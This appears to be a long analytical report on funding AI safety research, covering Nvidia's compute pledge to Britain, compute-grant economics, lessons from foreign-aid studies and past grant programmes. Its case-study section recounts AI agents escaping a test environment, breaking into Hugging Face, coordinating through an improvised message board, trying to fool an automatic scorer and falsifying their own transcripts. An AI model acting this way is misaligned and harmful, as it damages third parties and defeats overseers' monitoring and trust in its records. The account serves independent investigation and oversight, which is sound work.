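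Thinking Machines Lab may never use these powers to hide an embarrassing result, and it encourages recipients to publish. It allows separate agreements to override its standard terms, so a large university might negotiate better ones, though a student working alone probably couldn't. The company also receives a permanent right to use the research in its own products, which is a considerable return on credits for a service it already runs.

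### Nvidia's pledge

Nvidia's gift to Britain is much larger than any of these credit schemes. The company has pledged $250 million worth of computing time, or $50 million a year for five years, CNA reported on 14 October 2026. Nvidia plans to reserve the time for safety and security research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Part of the gift will support work with three institutions:

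- The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford, studies AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people.
- The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London (UCL), explores new open-source designs for AI and more accessible ways to build it.
- Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics.

Most of the compute is meant for other safety and security researchers in Britain. Nvidia will pay for them to use its cloud partners' machines in the UK. The parties still have to agree on which companies will provide the machines, how the system will work and the commercial terms.

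Nvidia's announcement also does not specify who will choose the projects outside the three institutions, or whether anyone can review papers before publication. These details matter more than the headline figure. If UKRI chose the projects and researchers could publish freely, the gift would work much like an extension of AIRR. If Nvidia chose the projects and adopted terms like those for Tinker, it could decide which weaknesses in its products became public.

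Some of this research could also make AI more capable, particularly SOFAIR's new designs and BOLD's work on systems that keep learning. Nvidia sells chips for both safety and capability work, so someone other than the recipients should check how much of the computing time goes to safety questions.

The three named institutions may also need the gift less than others. Saran (2026) reports in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* that AI labs at the two universities leading BOLD and SOFAIR received £60 million in June 2026. A small independent team with a good idea and no access to compute would probably gain more from each hour of computing time.

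Nvidia has several reasons to fund this research. Some of it will use OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents securely, and Sentry, one of its reference designs, so outside experts will test and improve its products. Researchers who learn to work with Nvidia's systems may ask for them in their next job. The payments go to cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Businesses will also want more chips if they come to trust AI agents.

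Nvidia has large commercial interests in Britain. City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal* reported that Nvidia and its partners plan to spend up to £11 billion on data centres there, including land and power as well as chips. The pledge is worth about £190 million at the exchange rate in Olson's column, or less than 2% of the £11 billion. The government's goodwill could easily be worth more to Nvidia than the gift costs.

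Nvidia is in one respect a better sponsor than a frontier developer, because it sells chips to many AI companies and so has less reason than OpenAI to suppress evidence that OpenAI's models are unsafe. But it has a strong reason to avoid research showing that companies should build fewer large models, or build them more slowly. When the chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the gift, he said that capability and safety "must advance together", which might discourage researchers who think safety should come first from applying.

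The British government gets research capacity without paying for it. CNA points out that Britain has no major AI developer and wants a leading role in testing AI and managing its risks. Ministers welcomed the pledge as a vote of confidence and linked it to Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The government could show that the gift isn't replacing public spending by publishing its planned spending on safety compute before the donated machines become available.

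### What a gift of $50 million costs

The amount of computing a gift provides depends on the price the donor puts on each chip-hour. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, Nvidia's gift of $50 million a year would buy 20 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,300 chips running all the time. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year, so the gift would provide about two fifths of that capacity, reserved for safety. If Nvidia instead valued each hour at a list price of $5.00, the same $50 million would provide only 10 million chip-hours.

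The cost to the supplier may be much lower than the stated value. A cloud company has already paid for its idle machines, so lending them out costs it mainly electricity and upkeep. If that comes to $0.60 an hour, 20 million hours cost $12 million, less than a quarter of the stated $50 million. If paying customers would have rented all the machines, the company gives up $50 million in revenue. If they would have rented half, the cost is $31 million, made up of $25 million in lost revenue and $6 million to run the other half.

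Under Nvidia's pledge, Nvidia pays a cloud partner to supply computing time to researchers. Suppose Nvidia negotiates a bulk price of $1.50 an hour and so pays $30 million for a gift valued at $50 million. If the partner has idle machines, it spends $12 million running them and keeps $18 million. In the short run that $18 million is rent, because the partner would have accepted less. The partner may spend some of it on new Nvidia chips, which would return part of the gift to Nvidia.

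A researcher who trains a model on an idle machine learns as much as one who pays full price, and society gives up less for the experiment. The lower cost matters when governments decide how much to offer the donor in return. A minister who offered Nvidia favours worth $50 million would have overpaid if the gift cost $30 million. The cost also matters to anyone comparing donors, since $50 million in cash from another foundation could buy 20 million chip-hours at $2.50 each or anything else a laboratory needs.

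The number of hours researchers have used, the type of chip and what they did with it are a better measure of compute grants than annual dollar value, which a provider could inflate by raising its list price.

### Whether the public should own the machines

Researchers at the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two organisations that study technology's effects on society, objected to NAIRR before it existed. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), they argued that a national programme that relied on the largest cloud companies would widen access to AI but also strengthen the companies that already controlled it, by giving them public money and making researchers more dependent on them.

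Donated compute weakens the first half of this objection, because the government isn't paying for it. The second half still applies, because a donation that runs out after five years can leave researchers with software, data and habits tied to one supplier. The government may then feel obliged to pay that supplier's prices to keep the research going.

Britain's experience only partly supports the usual objection to public computers, which is that governments build them slowly and pay too much, while a cloud company can offer new chips almost immediately. London Economics called the speed at which AIRR was set up "remarkable" by the standards of government projects, but a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh was held up by a long political argument over whether the previous government had set aside money for it. Public machines also age. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in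 the world rankings within a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

The government spent £225 million, or about $300 million, on Isambard-AI. If the machine lasts five years and researchers use 90% of its capacity, they will get about 215 million chip-hours, at a purchase cost of $1.40 each. Adding the same $0.60 for running costs brings the total to about $2.00 an hour, compared with $2.50 for renting. If researchers used only half the capacity, the cost would rise to more than $3.00. Under these rough assumptions, owning is cheaper if researchers use at least two thirds of the capacity.

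Isambard-AI is well above that level, so the claim that public ownership is more expensive looks weak in its case. However, the running cost and rental price used here are invented, and a fall in rental prices would favour renting. A sensible government might own enough machines to meet the demand it is sure of and rent more when demand rises. It would then depend less on any one company and have a better idea of what an hour of computing should cost.

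Public ownership means that Nvidia can't decide who uses Isambard-AI. The machine still depends on suppliers, since it runs on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia is one of AIRR's official partners.

### Lock-in, wasted credits and missing staff

Lock-in happens when changing suppliers costs so much that a user stays even if another supplier is better or cheaper. Suppose a team has written its experiments for one company's system and would need three months to move them. A rival would have to save the team more than three months' salaries to make switching worthwhile. Free credits can therefore be a good investment for a supplier, particularly if they reach people early in their careers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announced an offer of $250 per student to university classes that use the company's service.

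Governments can limit the problem by buying from several suppliers. Dawn uses Intel chips, and the Cambridge expansion added chips from AMD. Moving between types of chip takes work, but researchers at least have an alternative. In *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, the think tank IPPR recommends that the government buy technology as a single customer and write the right to switch suppliers into its contracts. The agreement with Nvidia could include similar terms, such as a right to move data and models elsewhere at no charge and a ban on requiring Nvidia's own software.

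Unused credits can also make a grant look bigger than it is. Tinker and OpenAI credits both expire after 12 months. If a team wins $50,000 in credits, spends three months hiring someone and uses only $30,000 worth before the deadline, the supplier can still announce a $50,000 grant. Suppliers have a reason to set expiry dates, because they need to plan capacity. But a supplier that cared more about the research than the announcement could extend the deadline or give the remaining credits to another team.

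A lack of staff may waste more computing time than expiry dates do. UKRI gives successful applicants up to 150,000 chip-hours to use within six months, worth $375,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, but no money. A professor without an engineer who can run large training jobs may have to turn down the award or use it badly. For first-time users, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 hours over three months, also without funding. The Tinker terms rule out charging university overheads to the grant, so a university that insists on overheads has to find the money elsewhere.

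Universities also have limited skilled help. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) describes a shared machine in northern England where demand for the newest chips exceeded supply while the older ones were partly unused. The university encouraged staff to try the older chips but could offer only limited support. A national count of chips would have included both kinds, although researchers clearly didn't find them equally useful.

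Nvidia's pledge could face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If every project used 150,000 hours, the size of a large UKRI award, 20 million hours would supply 133 projects a year. The Alignment Project, which pairs grants with compute, funded only about 60 in its first round, across eight countries. Britain may not have enough safety teams with the people and ideas to use that much computing time well. A few very large experiments could use it up, but they would need some of the most experienced engineers, whom AI companies also want to hire. A foundation could therefore make Nvidia's gift more useful by paying the salaries of people who know how to use it.

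### Oversight of subsidised compute

A public computer can also be used to build something dangerous. The company Prima Mente received a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI and has used the computer to train a medical model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The project aims to diagnose dementia, but the same computer can train other large models. Free computing time for companies may also speed up a race between developers, although the small firms that use Isambard-AI are far from leading such a race.

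Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why computing power is easier to oversee than data or ideas. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, chips can be counted, their owner can cut off a user's access, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Governments can use these features to see who is training large models, direct compute towards beneficial work, and enforce rules. They also warn that badly designed controls could invade people's privacy or concentrate power, and recommend exempting small users from controls and reviewing the rules regularly.

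Those who give away compute are well placed to follow this advice because they already receive proposals and measure how much each project uses. A beginner with 10,000 hours needs little more than an identity check. A team that asks for a million hours could describe the model it wants to train and the dangerous abilities that model might have, and agree to tests before releasing it. Safety researchers shouldn't get an automatic exemption, since some deliberately train models to deceive or plant hidden flaws in them. Those researchers need secure storage for such models and a plan for deleting them.

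The overseer needs to see enough to catch misuse without reading everything. Some Isambard-AI projects use patients' medical records, and a researcher testing an AI company's product wouldn't want that company to watch the experiment. A supplier that donates credits may be the only one who can see how researchers use its machines, which is another reason for an independent body to oversee large gifts. Before the terms of Nvidia's pledge are final, Britain could appoint UKRI or the AI Security Institute to oversee it, and require an annual list of projects, the hours each used and any papers a supplier delayed.

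## What foreign aid and natural-resource revenue show about outside money

The people meant to benefit from foreign aid don't pay for it, so they can't withhold payment if it does them no good. The same is true of most research grants. Economists have studied this problem in poor countries for decades, with far more data than anyone has on AI safety. In the 30 countries that depended most on aid between 1970 and 1990, aid equaled more than half of all other government revenue.

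Oil and minerals can create a similar problem. A *resource rent* is what a country earns from a natural resource above the cost of extracting it, and a government can fund itself with that income without asking its citizens for much. Hagen (2014) treats aid as the same kind of income in *Rents and the Political Economy of Development Aid*. Aid passes through many people between donors in rich countries and beneficiaries in poor ones, and many of these people can compete for a share. AI safety funding also passes through intermediaries. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which funds people changing careers, whose work should eventually protect the public.

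These economists studied countries, not laboratories, so any lesson for AI safety is an inference from a different setting.

### Whether aid works better in well-run countries

Donors have long hoped that aid would succeed if they chose the right recipients. In *Aid, policies, and growth*, Burnside and Dollar (2000) found that aid raised economic growth in developing countries with good budget, trade and monetary policies, but had little effect in countries with bad ones. Aid agencies and politicians quickly took up the finding, which gave them a reason to give aid and a rule for deciding who should get it.

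Burnside and Dollar estimated a formula for growth in income per person, using four-year averages from 1970 to 1993:

growth = β₁ × aid + β₂ × aid × policy + other factors

The formula counts aid as a percentage of national output. The policy score combines the government's budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. One more percentage point of aid therefore changes annual growth by β₁ + β₂ × policy. In the original data, β₁ was about −0.02 and β₂ was 0.19, so extra aid had almost no effect at a policy score of 0 but added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth at a score of 2. The economists got this result only by leaving out five unusual observations. In the full data, they found a similar pattern only after adding another term to the formula.

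In *New Data, New Doubts*, Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003) used the same formula but extended the data to 1997 and filled gaps in the earlier years. This increased the sample from 275 observations in 56 countries to 356 in 62. With unusual observations again left out, β₂ changed from 0.19 to −0.15 and β₁ became 0.20. Taken literally, these estimates mean that aid helped badly run countries and slightly harmed well-run ones, but neither was statistically different from zero. They also tried 20 combinations of countries, years and methods that went beyond the original sample. The original pattern was significant in only one, which is about what chance might produce.

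They concluded only that the data no longer showed that aid works where policy is good, not that aid fails. Burnside and Dollar (2004) accepted in their reply, *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, that this was a "significant challenge". They traced the change to eight added countries, which supplied only about 25 observations for the original period. Jordan and Papua New Guinea, for instance, had fairly good policies and plenty of aid but grew surprisingly slowly.

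Burnside and Dollar still believed that policy mattered, partly because case studies of successful aid usually describe a government that was already doing sensible things. They also grouped the countries in the new data by policy and aid. After allowing for other factors, those with the best policies grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster than those with the worst, whatever their level of aid. Among countries with good policies, those with the most aid grew 0.66 points faster than those with less, but this difference could have been due to chance.

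Countries with good policies grew faster, but that doesn't show that aid caused any of the growth. Similarly, a research funder can't tell what its grant added just by looking at a strong laboratory's papers.

Economists later linked aid's success to many other conditions, such as a location outside the tropics, a recent civil war or a fall in export prices. The variety suggests many of these results are fragile too. Anyone studying when AI safety grants work would have far fewer cases to compare.

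### What happened when aid fell

*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2017) uses a better way to separate the effect of aid from other influences on growth. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, has used a limit on income per person since 1987 to help decide which countries qualify. The limit rose only with inflation, from $580 at first to $1,175 by 2010. A country whose income moves from just below the limit to just above it has hardly changed, but it can expect less aid.

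Between 1987 and 2010, 35 countries crossed the limit from below. Galiani and colleagues estimate that aid then fell by about 59% as a share of national income, and that each additional 1% of national income received in aid raised annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. A country that lost aid worth 3% of its income would therefore grow about one percentage point a year more slowly. The main reason seems to be lower investment, although the evidence for this is weaker.

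Countries cross the limit by growing, so a few lucky years followed by a return to normal growth could look like the effect of losing aid. The economists adjusted for earlier growth, and they found similar results when they repeated the analysis with income smoothed to remove short-term luck. The size of the fall in aid is less clear, because the unadjusted average in the sample fell only from 8.5% of national income to 7.4%. The economists' larger estimate presumably reflects their adjustments for differences between countries and periods.

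This is good evidence that aid can raise growth, but it comes from countries that had done well enough to cross the limit. They may have had less corruption and better policies than countries that stayed below it. Losing aid may also do more harm than gaining the same amount does good, because a government can't easily adjust its plans. And the study measures only short-run effects, so it provides little evidence of what decades of aid do to a country's institutions.

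When IDA reduced its aid, other donors tended to cut theirs too instead of filling the gap, apparently because they treated IDA's limit as a sign of where aid was most needed. Smaller AI safety funds might treat Coefficient's decisions the same way. If they did, a laboratory that lost its largest grant could lose several others, even if its work hadn't changed.

### Health aid and the money it replaces

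Aid's effect on growth is hard to measure because growth has so many causes. Health aid often has a narrower aim. To test mosquito nets, researchers can give them to some villages and not others, then compare death rates. Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018), in *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, combined such trials and found that treated nets reduced child deaths from all causes by about 17%. A donor to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets, can therefore be fairly sure that the nets work, even if aid's effect on growth remains disputed.

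Some safety research allows a similar test. A funder could pay one team to build a safeguard and another to attack it, then count how often the attacks succeed. But no trial can count the catastrophes that alignment theory has prevented. Funders that insisted on measurable results would probably support more work on safeguards and less on theory, even if the theory was more valuable. The success of health aid is a reason to measure results where possible, but it doesn't justify funding only research with measurable results.

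Even a perfect trial of nets can't show whether the government would have bought them anyway. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) used data from 1995 to 2006 to estimate this kind of fungibility. For each dollar of health aid a government received, it spent an estimated $0.43 to $1.14 less of its own money on health. If donors gave $10 million, total health spending might rise by as much as $5.7 million or fall by as much as $1.4 million.

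By contrast, aid that went to organisations outside government was associated with governments spending more of their own money on health. The estimates are disputed because they depend on poor records of government spending. Batniji and Bendavid (2012), in *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?*, removed conflicting and extreme data and no longer found significant displacement. Displacement isn't necessarily wasteful, since a government might use the freed money to build schools, but a donor that cares only about health would have got less for its money than it thought.

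Restricting a grant to one purpose prevents this only if the grant is large enough. Suppose a laboratory already planned to spend $600,000 of its own money on testing models. With a $500,000 grant for testing, it could spend every dollar as promised, move $500,000 of its own money elsewhere and do no extra tests. With a $900,000 grant, it would have to add at least $300,000 of testing. A funder therefore needs to see the laboratory's whole budget, including what it planned to spend before the grant, because receipts for the grant alone show very little about whether testing increased.

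### What donors want from aid

Governments often give aid for reasons that have little to do with poverty. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, Alesina and Dollar (2000) found that politics and strategy influenced where aid went as much as recipients' needs and policies did. Donors gave more to their former colonies, and Egypt and Israel received much more than their other characteristics would predict. A later reanalysis confirmed the effect of colonial history but found the results for some political variables less stable.

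These patterns show where aid goes, but not whether a donor's motive makes the aid less useful. One way to find out is to study the temporary members of the United Nations Security Council. They hold ten of its 15 seats for two-year terms, and powerful governments want their votes. The United States gives these countries more aid during their terms. They also receive favourable loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but not if they vote against the United States.

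Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2018), in *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth*, compared aid that donors promised during a country's time on the UN Security Council with aid promised at other times. Aid promised during membership did significantly less for growth. The result also held for Africa alone, where countries follow the strictest rules about taking turns, so the timing of a country's membership has little to do with its economy. This makes it more likely that the donors' motives explain the difference.

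The study weakens the argument that a donor's self-interest doesn't matter because a useful result is just as useful whatever the donor wanted. That is true of any one result, but a donor's motive may affect how many useful results its grants produce. A government that gives aid to win a vote has what it paid for once the vote is cast, so it has less reason to check whether anyone built the road it funded. A company that funds safety research for its reputation may also lose interest after the announcement. Nobody has tested whether this happens with research grants, and a company that also needs the research would have a good reason to keep checking.

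Selfish motives can also increase total aid. Exporters in rich countries lobby for aid because they expect some of the money to be spent on their products, and aid budgets might be smaller without their support. Nvidia's gift of computing time to Britain may be a similar case, since a donor with nothing to gain might not have offered so much. The public can accept such a gift and still object to the parts that mainly serve the donor.

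Donors can hide their influence by giving through someone else. The United States has tended to use its own aid to influence the votes of its allies on the council. It has used international lenders for politically distant countries, where open support might cause opposition at home, because voters then find it harder to tell who was responsible. AI safety funders have more innocent reasons to use intermediaries, such as saving staff time. But an intermediary that doesn't publish the original source of each grant makes it harder for outsiders to spot a conflict of interest.

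### How easy money can weaken accountability

A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. Suppose $800 million of its $1 billion budget comes from taxes. If bad policies reduce tax revenue by a tenth, it loses $80 million. If the $800 million comes from oil or aid instead, and the other $200 million from taxes, it loses $20 million. Citizens who pay little tax may also watch government spending less closely.

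Outside money also rewards people for pursuing it. In a textbook model, *n* identical groups compete for a sum *R*, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on lobbying. Each group does best by spending (*n* − 1)*R*/*n*², so together they spend (*n* − 1)*R*/*n*. Two groups competing for $100 million would spend $50 million, and five would spend $80 million. Lobbying then uses up most of the money's value before any of it goes to public services such as schools, and it occupies some of the country's ablest people.

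*Foreign aid and rent-seeking* (Svensson, 2000) uses a more elaborate model to explain why aid often seemed to achieve so little. In the model, giving a government more revenue can, under some conditions, leave the country with fewer public goods. One interpretation is that rival groups may leave a small budget alone but start to fight over it as it grows. Even the expectation of aid can increase the fighting and reduce useful public spending. For example, groups that expect donors to rescue the country from a crisis have less reason to prevent one.

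The harm may disappear if donors can commit to a policy in advance and keep to it. Svensson also found some preliminary evidence for the model. Aid and other windfalls were associated with more corruption in countries likely to have competing social groups, and donors did not systematically favour less corrupt countries.

In *The curse of aid*, Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2008) examined whether aid damages democracy, using data on 108 countries from 1960 to 1999 and a democracy index with a 10-point range. If a country's aid over five years, as a share of output, was at the 75th percentile of the sample, its score fell by between half a point and almost one point. Oil revenue also reduced democracy, but the researchers called aid "a bigger curse than oil". The cause is hard to establish in this kind of study because donors may send more aid to countries whose politics are already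 getting worse.

Bank records provide more direct evidence of money being diverted. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, compared the timing of aid payments to very aid-dependent countries with changes in those countries' deposits abroad. When aid arrived, deposits rose sharply in financial centres known for secrecy, but not in others. If aid had just coincided with a good season for exporters, deposits should have risen in both. Wars, natural disasters and financial crises didn't explain the pattern either.

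In a country with average dependence on aid, the increase equaled about 7.5% of the aid, and the share tended to rise with dependence. Country totals don't identify the accounts' owners, and they would miss money that people stole and spent at home. Still, the estimate is well below what the harshest critics of aid would expect, and a donor that lost 7.5% of its money to theft could still do a great deal of good with the rest.

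Other studies contradict the idea of a general curse. Dalgaard and Olsson compared many countries and found that those with more aid had less corruption, while those with more resource revenue had more corruption. Djankov and colleagues found nearly the reverse for aid and oil, although they measured democracy rather than corruption. Aid may be safer than oil in some respects because a donor can demand accounts or stop paying. Another possible explanation is that donors prefer less corrupt countries, although Svensson found no sign of this.

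*The Amplification Effect* argues that aid strengthens whatever political institutions a country already has, rather than turning dictatorships into democracies or democracies into dictatorships. This could help reconcile some of the results. If something similar is true of research organisations, a large grant would help a group whose staff can challenge the director and make matters worse in a group where they can't. A funder would then learn more from talking to former employees before making the grant than from reading progress reports afterwards.

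### How far the comparison holds

Research groups resemble aid-dependent governments in some ways and differ from them in others.

| | Governments living on aid or oil | Research groups living on grants |
|---|---|---|
| Power over other people | Can tax, arrest and censor | None |
| If they perform badly | Often stay in power | Can close, and their staff can work elsewhere |
| Alternative income | Taxes | Other funders, sometimes customers |
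| Whether beneficiaries can judge the work | Often, as with a road or clinic | Rarely |
| What a donor can enforce | Little against a sovereign state | The terms of a contract |

A given amount of outside money should do less damage to a research group than to a government. The most alarming findings about aid don't apply, because a research nonprofit can't cancel an election or arrest its critics. Aid can free a government from relying on its taxpayers, but a nonprofit has no taxpayers to begin with. If it becomes wasteful, its funder can support a rival and good researchers can leave, whereas citizens of a badly run country may have nowhere to go.

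That protection works only if the funder notices the problem and is willing to act. A funder that helped start an organisation may not want to admit that it failed. One donor supplies more than half of the listed money for AI safety, so its reluctance could keep a weak group funded for years. Part of any large increase in funding could also go into higher pay.

In one respect, the public is less able to judge safety research than aid. A villager can see that a clinic has no medicine and complain to a local official or a journalist. Very few people can tell whether a proof about AI alignment is useful, and the people a future system might harm don't know who they are. A research group's director therefore hears from donors much more often than from the people the work is supposed to protect. The director may spend months on a report a donor wants and little time finding out whether anyone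 has used the group's last method.

AI safety nonprofits can also depend more heavily on outside money than countries that receive aid. In the study by Galiani and colleagues, aid was worth about 8% of national income in a typical country, whereas many safety nonprofits have almost no income except grants. Some could earn money by selling tests or advice, but their most likely customers are AI companies, and depending on those companies would be more awkward than depending on grants.

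A foundation with a large endowment may be the closest match for an oil state. It can spend for decades without satisfying the people it is supposed to serve, and nobody can vote out its board. A regulator can step in if the foundation breaks the law, but not because its grants achieved nothing. Studies of aid are of little help here, since they mostly treat the donor as the one who should hold others to account.

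Funders could still borrow some ideas from the aid debate. Before renewing a grant, they could ask the intended users of the research, such as government testers, engineers at several AI companies and security staff at hospitals, whether they had used the results. They could also publish in advance what would lead them to stop paying, much like the commitments in Svensson's model, so that a recipient would gain less from lobbying for another chance. Unless they found fraud or danger, they could reduce support over a year or more, because a sudden loss of money may do more harm than the original grant did good.

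## What funded safety research has delivered

A grant can prevent harm only if it produces a finding, a developer or regulator uses the finding, and that use stops something bad from happening. Funders can usually show that their money produced papers, because researchers name their funders in print. There are also some good examples of companies and the public using funded work. Almost nobody has measured whether that use reduced harm.

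### Three grant programmes

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024. For the second, it chose 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals, and their grants averaged at least $450,000.

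Many of the second-round projects could be directly useful to a developer. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cyber operations with and without AI tools, and the nonprofit SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can do tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. But the Frontier Model Forum gave only the recipients and project titles in its December 2025 announcement. Neither the announcement nor the fund's main page lists any resulting papers or mentions a company that changed a model because of one. The second round may be too recent to have produced results, since the Forum announced those grants 11 months after applications closed.

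The fund also lost its independent manager. The Meridian Institute, which had run it from the beginning, said in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body, took over. The Forum plans to spend what is left of the money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, though Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

Even if the fund's recipients published a lot, their results would be hard to credit to the fund, because recipients can have other backers. FAR.AI, for example, had at least four others in 2025. If five funders each counted the same ten papers, they would report 50 in total.

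The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme combined public money with funding from Good Ventures and Coefficient. It offered up to $800,000 per project, for projects lasting up to three years, to research machine-learning systems that stay safe in unexpected conditions. The first awards, in 2023, totalled $10.9 million. The foundation's public database lists papers for individual awards, which makes the research easier to trace than the AI Safety Fund's, but there seems to be no independent evaluation of the whole programme, and some of its projects may only now be finishing.

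In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, with $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. OpenAI disbanded its own Superalignment team five months later, so the people best placed to use the results had left or moved to other work. Researchers have published papers acknowledging the grants, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an account of what it learned from them.

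Together these programmes come to about $31 million, less than 2% of the 2026 total in Manifund's table. Their poor follow-up matters mainly because funders are now committing far more money and can't use these programmes to learn which kinds of grants work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The public benefit is much clearer for an investigation from August 2026. A month earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The same day, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research jointly published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

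The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to get a secret piece of data, called a flag. Some exercises are impossible by accident, because the weakness can't be exploited. No model had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

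#### Who paid for the investigation

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, including OpenAI, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on donations, and its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes plans to use the money to develop ways of testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents. Donors were therefore paying for the relevant expertise almost two years before the break-in.

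Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, took part as a contractor for METR. Coefficient Giving mentioned his work in describing its latest award to Redwood, but Redwood's earlier funding probably did more to make that work possible.

OpenAI might have paid for some investigation even without METR. It also used the security company CrowdStrike, which was helping its lawyers. A paid contractor could probably have traced how the agents got in, but a client's lawyers often control what it can publish. The main benefit of the donors' money was therefore probably that the public learned more.

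#### What OpenAI allowed

OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its offices for the three investigators, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the reasoning the models write out before they act. They also got more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised, and talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

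If the investigators had stopped after two days instead of making extra visits, they would have had to judge how the agents cooperated from a small and unrepresentative sample. At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit it added a much broader set, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. METR estimates that the agents in the final data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

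OpenAI still set important limits on the investigation. It had locked away the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't run it, and they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and excluded its safeguards, its response to the attack and its plans to prevent another. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct excerpts of the models' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

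Refusing a developer's money doesn't remove the influence that comes from needing its permission, and METR was also unusually frank about that influence. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions.

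#### What the public learned

The two reports cover different parts of the incident and sometimes disagree.

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | No total in its main account | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to the exercises | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
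| How did they organise themselves? | They developed rules for messages and for settling conflicts | They also had a coordinator, which sent hundreds of assignments |
| Did they falsify their own records? | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained small, successful falsifications |
| How far did they get? | They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers and copied four private code repositories | Outside the investigation |
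| What warnings did OpenAI miss? | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July led it to the agents' activity, but it did not grasp how significant their communication was | Outside the investigation |

The disagreement about motive matters most for preventing another attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, so they didn't need to steal answers. But their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for details of the scorer so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built this check, and the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

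OpenAI's report presents the attack on Hugging Face as a search for solutions. News stories had commonly described it as an attempt to steal answers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The two accounts overlap, because OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to deceive the scorer. A company that believed the news stories might respond by hiding its answer keys better, but that would have done little here because the agents could already produce the answers.

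The investigators also learned how the agents divided the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with the coordinator. Some risked failing their own exercise by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the others. A company that watched each agent separately could easily miss this kind of cooperation.

The two statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. In the cases METR found, an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use records other than the transcripts METR received. A developer that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour would want to know whether they do.

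#### From knowledge to less harm

The findings quickly reached people outside the field. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used the incident to explain why better security alone won't prevent similar escapes. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

It is much less clear that the investigation made another attack less likely. OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July, nine days before it reached an agreement with METR, and it had strong reasons of its own to fix its security. It later expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't test that claim because METR's agreement didn't cover OpenAI's fixes. A good follow-up grant would pay outsiders to test it, if OpenAI gave them access.

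### When safety research makes AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the safety method that companies have used most widely, and it may also have done the most to make AI profitable. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. This lets developers teach a goal that they can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule.

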